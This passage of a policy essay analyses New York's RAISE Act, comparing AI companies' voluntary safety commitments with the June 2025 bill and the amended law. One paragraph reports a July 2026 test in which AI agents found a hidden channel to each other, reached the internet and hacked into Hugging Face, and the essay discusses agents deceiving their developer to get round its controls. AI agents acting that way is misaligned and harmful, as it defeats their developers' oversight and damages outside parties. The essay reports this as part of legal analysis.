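Much of the opposition faded after Hochul signed the act in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. In a statement Andrews quoted, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he still preferred a single national standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC, which had wanted a veto in June, now welcomed the law. *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (Samuels, 2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". CNBC reported that even Leading the Future came to support the law while still spending money against one of the law's sponsors. The investors' network was less supportive, saying in *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that it shared the law's intent but still objected to a growing patchwork.

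They were praising a version in which Hochul had replaced much of the June bill with California's wording, which AI companies and startups had been asking for, according to Axios. Their support therefore doesn't show that they had accepted the June bill. It suggests that they objected mainly to what New York would have added to California's rules, including the release ban and the requirement that safety plans be reasonable. Or they may have cared most about having one set of rules, whatever the rules were.

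### The European code as proof

In August 2025, Gounardes and Bores called the claim that developers could not follow such rules "a lie", pointing to developers' signatures on the EU's Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign.

The argument is good when applied to the duty to have a plan. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that signers must keep a safety framework, reassess it at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A company that accepts those terms in the EU can't easily claim that New York's requirements for a published plan and a yearly review are impossible to meet. This applies to xAI too, because its partial signature covers the relevant chapter.

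Even Meta, which refused to sign the code, has to comply with the EU's AI Act, so signing was less voluntary than the sponsors implied. The signatures also came too early to show whether anyone would follow it. They are irrelevant to the release ban, where the difficulty was guessing what a New York court would call unreasonable.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

Bores told Transformer that he wrote the bill because companies had failed to live up to the spirit of the White House commitments. He said they were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public reports on safety.

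*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether companies kept their promises. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. Two of them independently answered every question for all 16 signers, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

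The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had signed only that July. The four signers that the June 2025 bill would probably have covered (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) averaged about 77 percent, so the companies Bores wanted to regulate had a better record than the rest.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven, including Meta, scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes can't produce an average that high.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only those two showed that their red-teaming covered every type of risk named in the commitments.

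A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Google, for example, might guard its model weights very well but say little about how. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study is a good measure of how much an outsider could confirm, which for weight security was almost nothing.

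### Did they keep their Seoul promises?

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which is easy to check. Sixteen companies signed originally and four joined later. METR lists twelve of the twenty with published frameworks and six without, including Mistral AI and three Chinese developers, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung separately because IBM only summarized its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that failed to keep the promise, which would match METR's list if IBM and Samsung were counted as failures.

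The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise, in some cases despite having published something. xAI had only a draft, and its finished framework came six months late.

xAI is also responsible for the clearest case of a missing safety report. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who report the case, add that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded limits in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained those limits. xAI never signed the White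 House commitments, so the episode supports Bores's general complaint but not his charge about those particular promises.

The same researchers graded all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and the median was 18. These low marks don't mean that the companies broke 82 percent of their promises. They show how little the documents promised by the standards of older industries. (The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

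Many frameworks are vague, saying that a company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept such a commitment.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly, with seven outside experts grading nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full safety framework two years after promising one.

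| Company | White House promises with public evidence, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The columns measure different things, so a drop from left to right does not show a decline over time. The letter grades are the least useful for judging whether companies kept their promises, because they cover matters such as military contracts and benchmark results. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its graders share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Mistral told Axios that the index penalized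 open models.

### Promises that changed

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If the 173 new commitments the companies added also count as changes, that share falls to just under half.

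Companies often left these changes out of their explanations. In 64 percent of cases where a company had published an account of its revision, readers could not have learned from it exactly what had changed. In 30 percent, the account left out even the general type of commitment affected. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly by AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace. It removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its levels.

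Anthropic's Claude models did much of the initial sorting for this study, and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions. On a sample of fifty cases, two other Claude models put the share of changes that weakened a commitment at 77 and 78 percent, compared with 85 percent under Zhu's decisions. Like the other studies, this one covers what companies wrote, so it can't show whether their safety work became worse.

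The sponsors' more cautious claim, that the act would make companies keep their word, has a weakness. If a law enforced only what each company currently promised, the safest response would be to promise less. The June 2025 bill guarded against that by requiring each company's safety plan to be reasonable and by banning unreasonably risky releases, whatever the plan said.

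## The amended law compared with the promises

The legislature put part of the sponsors' argument into the amended law. In a finding in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act, it said that major AI developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks as an industry best practice. But it also said that not all developers were giving the public consistent and sufficient information, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". Most of the amended law deals with this disclosure problem.

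### Companies write the plan and must follow it

Section 1421 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company must describe in detail how it handles ten matters, including:

- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards, and reviewing whether they are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
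- protecting unreleased model weights;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- managing risks from models it uses internally, including models that get around its oversight.

Most of this list resembles what companies promised at Seoul. Under section 1427, the attorney general can seek a fine if a company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

Bores's summary of the act, "design your own safety plan and stick to it", therefore fits the amended law much better than the June 2025 bill he was defending. The June bill also required the plan's protections to be reasonable, which the amended law does not.

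In one respect, the amended law requires less than the companies promised at Seoul. Section 1421 requires a company to explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, but it does not require the company's framework to include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. That was the strongest of the Seoul promises, and it remains voluntary unless a company includes it in its framework, in which case the state can enforce it.

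### The governor's rewrite

When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers introduced the replacement on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27. The replacement repealed the June text entirely.

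Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that the amended law's core transparency requirements were identical to those of SB 53 and that many passages were copied directly from it. They thought Hochul probably chose the California model because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

New York's amended law copied California's SB 53, which Anthropic had already described much as Bores described his own bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it became law and said the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". After New York amended its law, Morrison Foerster advised developers to check whether they could use their existing frameworks to comply.

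The table shows what New York gave up.

| Subject | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Quality of the safety plan | Protections had to be reasonable | Plan must be detailed, but the company chooses its content |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm |
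| Test records | Keep while the model is in use, plus five years | No such duty |
| State access to the full plan | On request | None in the text, though the state may require it by rule |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney general could seek one | Only fines mentioned, though remedies in other laws remain |

An incident in July 2026 shows how much narrower incident reporting became. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased model, with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

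The June bill could have required a report, since it covered models that acted on their own and raised the risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The state's best remaining argument would be that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI to subvert its controls. It would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and that the test was not designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI might have to report such an incident, but it would have room to argue that the law did not require it to.

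### Duties that no company had promised

The amended law still imposes several duties that go beyond the companies' voluntary commitments, so it does more than write those commitments into law.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the June bill. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for ordinary reports.

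**Risks from internal use.** Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from New York's freedom of information law. At Seoul, companies promised only to share more detailed information with trusted bodies as appropriate.

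**Registration and fees.** A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of oversight. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and a company that fails to file can be penalized $1,000 a day.

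**Misleading statements.** The amended law bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. This is broader than the June bill, which applied only to statements about the required documents and only if the company acted knowingly. The amended law excuses a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim in a blog post could break the law.

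These duties would cost companies some money and privacy, but none of them sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

The duties also apply to more developers than the fines do. Section 1427 lets the attorney general seek fines only from large frontier developers. A startup with little revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents and publish basic information about its model, but Section 1427 sets no fine for failing to do so.

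### Does the law require outside testing?

One of the ten matters a framework covers is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of safeguards. The sponsors' announcement of the signing listed this among the things companies must describe. It is less clear whether a company must use third parties.

The wording leaves unclear whether companies must use outside testers. A company must describe in detail how it handles their use, which would be hard if it used none, so the legislature seems to have expected some outside testing. But because the duty is only to describe, a company might comply by writing that it relies on its own staff and explaining why.

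Another clause makes the weaker reading more likely. Under New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large developer releasing a new model must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could presumably report that none were involved. The Seoul commitments also left open how much third-party evaluators would be involved.

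The amended RAISE Act doesn't require an independent audit, although a December 2025 summary by Davis Wright Tremaine listed one as a requirement. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires third-party audits, and the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* calls it the first in the country to do so.

However, a company that promises outside testing in its framework has to carry it out. If it says that independent biologists will examine every new model before release, it can be fined for releasing one without that examination.

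### An example: a company breaks its framework

In the earlier example, a model raised novices' success at planning a dangerous virus by 25 percentage points, within the developer's own limit of 30. The attorney general could have sued under the June bill, but not under the amended law, because the company kept to its framework.

Suppose the model raises success by 35 points and the company releases it anyway. The attorney general has to prove that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework contained the limit and that it released a model that exceeded it, but not that the limit was sensible or that anyone was hurt. This case is much easier to make than one about unreasonable risk. The sponsors described this kind of case when they spoke of making companies keep their promises.

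The penalties are small relative to a large company's revenue. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The first-violation maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above $500 million, and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion. If a company also falsely claimed to have followed its framework, the attorney general might treat that claim as another violation.

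A fine that small is unlikely to stop a company from releasing a model it expects to earn billions from. The fine might still matter because a public lawsuit would damage the company's reputation with customers, but critics and journalists could already embarrass companies that broke their promises.

The case would also be harder if the framework said that the company "may" delay a model above the limit, because a company can't break a promise that vague. The attorney general could instead argue that the framework wasn't detailed enough to comply with section 1421, since the law also allows fines for failing to publish a "compliant document". A court would then have to decide how much detail is enough.

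### An example: a company rewrites its framework

The developer could also avoid the fine by raising its limit to 40 points before the release. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need the state's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification, although the developer could be fined for a misleading one. The law also doesn't specify which version binds the developer between the change and its publication.

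Anthropic made such a change on February 24, 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework".

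Anthropic justified dropping the promise in a blog post quoted by Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Bores had described a similar race in his op-ed, but he used it to argue for a legal minimum.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider giving a personal view pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic therefore didn't break its policy by changing it, though people who took the pause as a firm promise had reason to feel misled. The new version added plans for public risk reports and external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)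 lists four more revisions between April and July.

SB 53, which has the same rule about publishing changes, had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped the commitment. But in December 2025, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) had introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, separate from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If only the compliance framework counts as the legal framework, changing the voluntary policy did not trigger the 30-day rule.

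A regulator might object that the voluntary policy also fits New York's legal definition, which covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. If the objection failed, a company could put its modest commitments in the legal document and its ambitious ones in another, and the state could enforce only the modest ones. The ban on misleading statements would still cover what the company said about either document.

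Even if the rule had applied, it would have changed little, because Anthropic published both the new text and its reasons on the day the change took effect. The rule would have more effect on companies that revise their frameworks quietly, a practice Zhu found to be common.

### A shared standard or promises that companies can rewrite

Hochul presented the law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*). Phillips-Robins and Singer also welcomed the similarity between the two states' laws, because it spared developers most of the extra work that critics of state regulation had predicted. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

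Good arguments support this view. Regulators in 2026 don't know how much biological knowledge a model should be allowed to have, and a limit written into law might soon be out of date. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and a company that weakens its limits has to say so. The law also binds large developers that never signed the voluntary promises, which supports the sponsors' claim that it extends those promises to the whole industry.

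The case against the amended law is that the state enforces whatever promises a company is currently willing to make. Every large developer must have a plan, but two companies could comply with very different limits, and the one with the looser limits would still have the advantage in a race. Phillips-Robins and Singer themselves warned that the laws might prove "merely symbolic" if states lacked the capacity to enforce them, and noted that neither law specifies what officials should do with the risk reports they receive.

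The state has one way to strengthen the law without returning to the legislature. Section 1429 lets the new oversight office write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. DWT noted that California gave its agency no such broad power. The office could demand copies of frameworks or more information after an incident, but the section gives it no clear authority to set safety limits or restore the release ban.

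### Preparing for January 2027

The oversight office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office opened a registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register.

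Hochul opened a research center at Binghamton University on the same day, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This could provide some of the outside scrutiny that the law doesn't clearly require companies to arrange.

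A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she had chosen Cristy Phillips to lead it and was still hiring. Neither Chip Dispatch nor EconoTimes mentioned any new rules from DIGIT. A state spokesperson would not tell reporters what action a company could face for failing to register.

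### Whether federal law will override it

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. DWT thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets. Phillips-Robins and Singer were less worried. They noted that a leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law but the published order had not. They also argued that probably only Congress could block the RAISE Act.

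A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On audits, the bill would go further beyond the companies' promises than New York's law does. At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

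The amended law lets a company follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of New York's if DIGIT decides the federal standard is at least as strict and the company sends the state copies of its reports. This option does not cover the framework or registration.

### What the sponsors asked for next

In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill to expand the law, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. Gounardes said that "we can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves", according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would require state-licensed examiners to assess companies' safety practices. It would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research, and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities. It would also cover companies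 based on their spending, including well-funded developers with no product on sale.

After the Hugging Face incident, Bores and Gounardes also joined lawmakers from California and Illinois in calling on leading developers to negotiate a new voluntary commitment, a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. Companies would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, and third parties would verify the slowdown. A joint agreement could answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. The lawmakers said the agreement would not replace legislation. But the amended law does not regulate the speed of development, so New York could enforce such a pledge only against a company that wrote it into its own framework.
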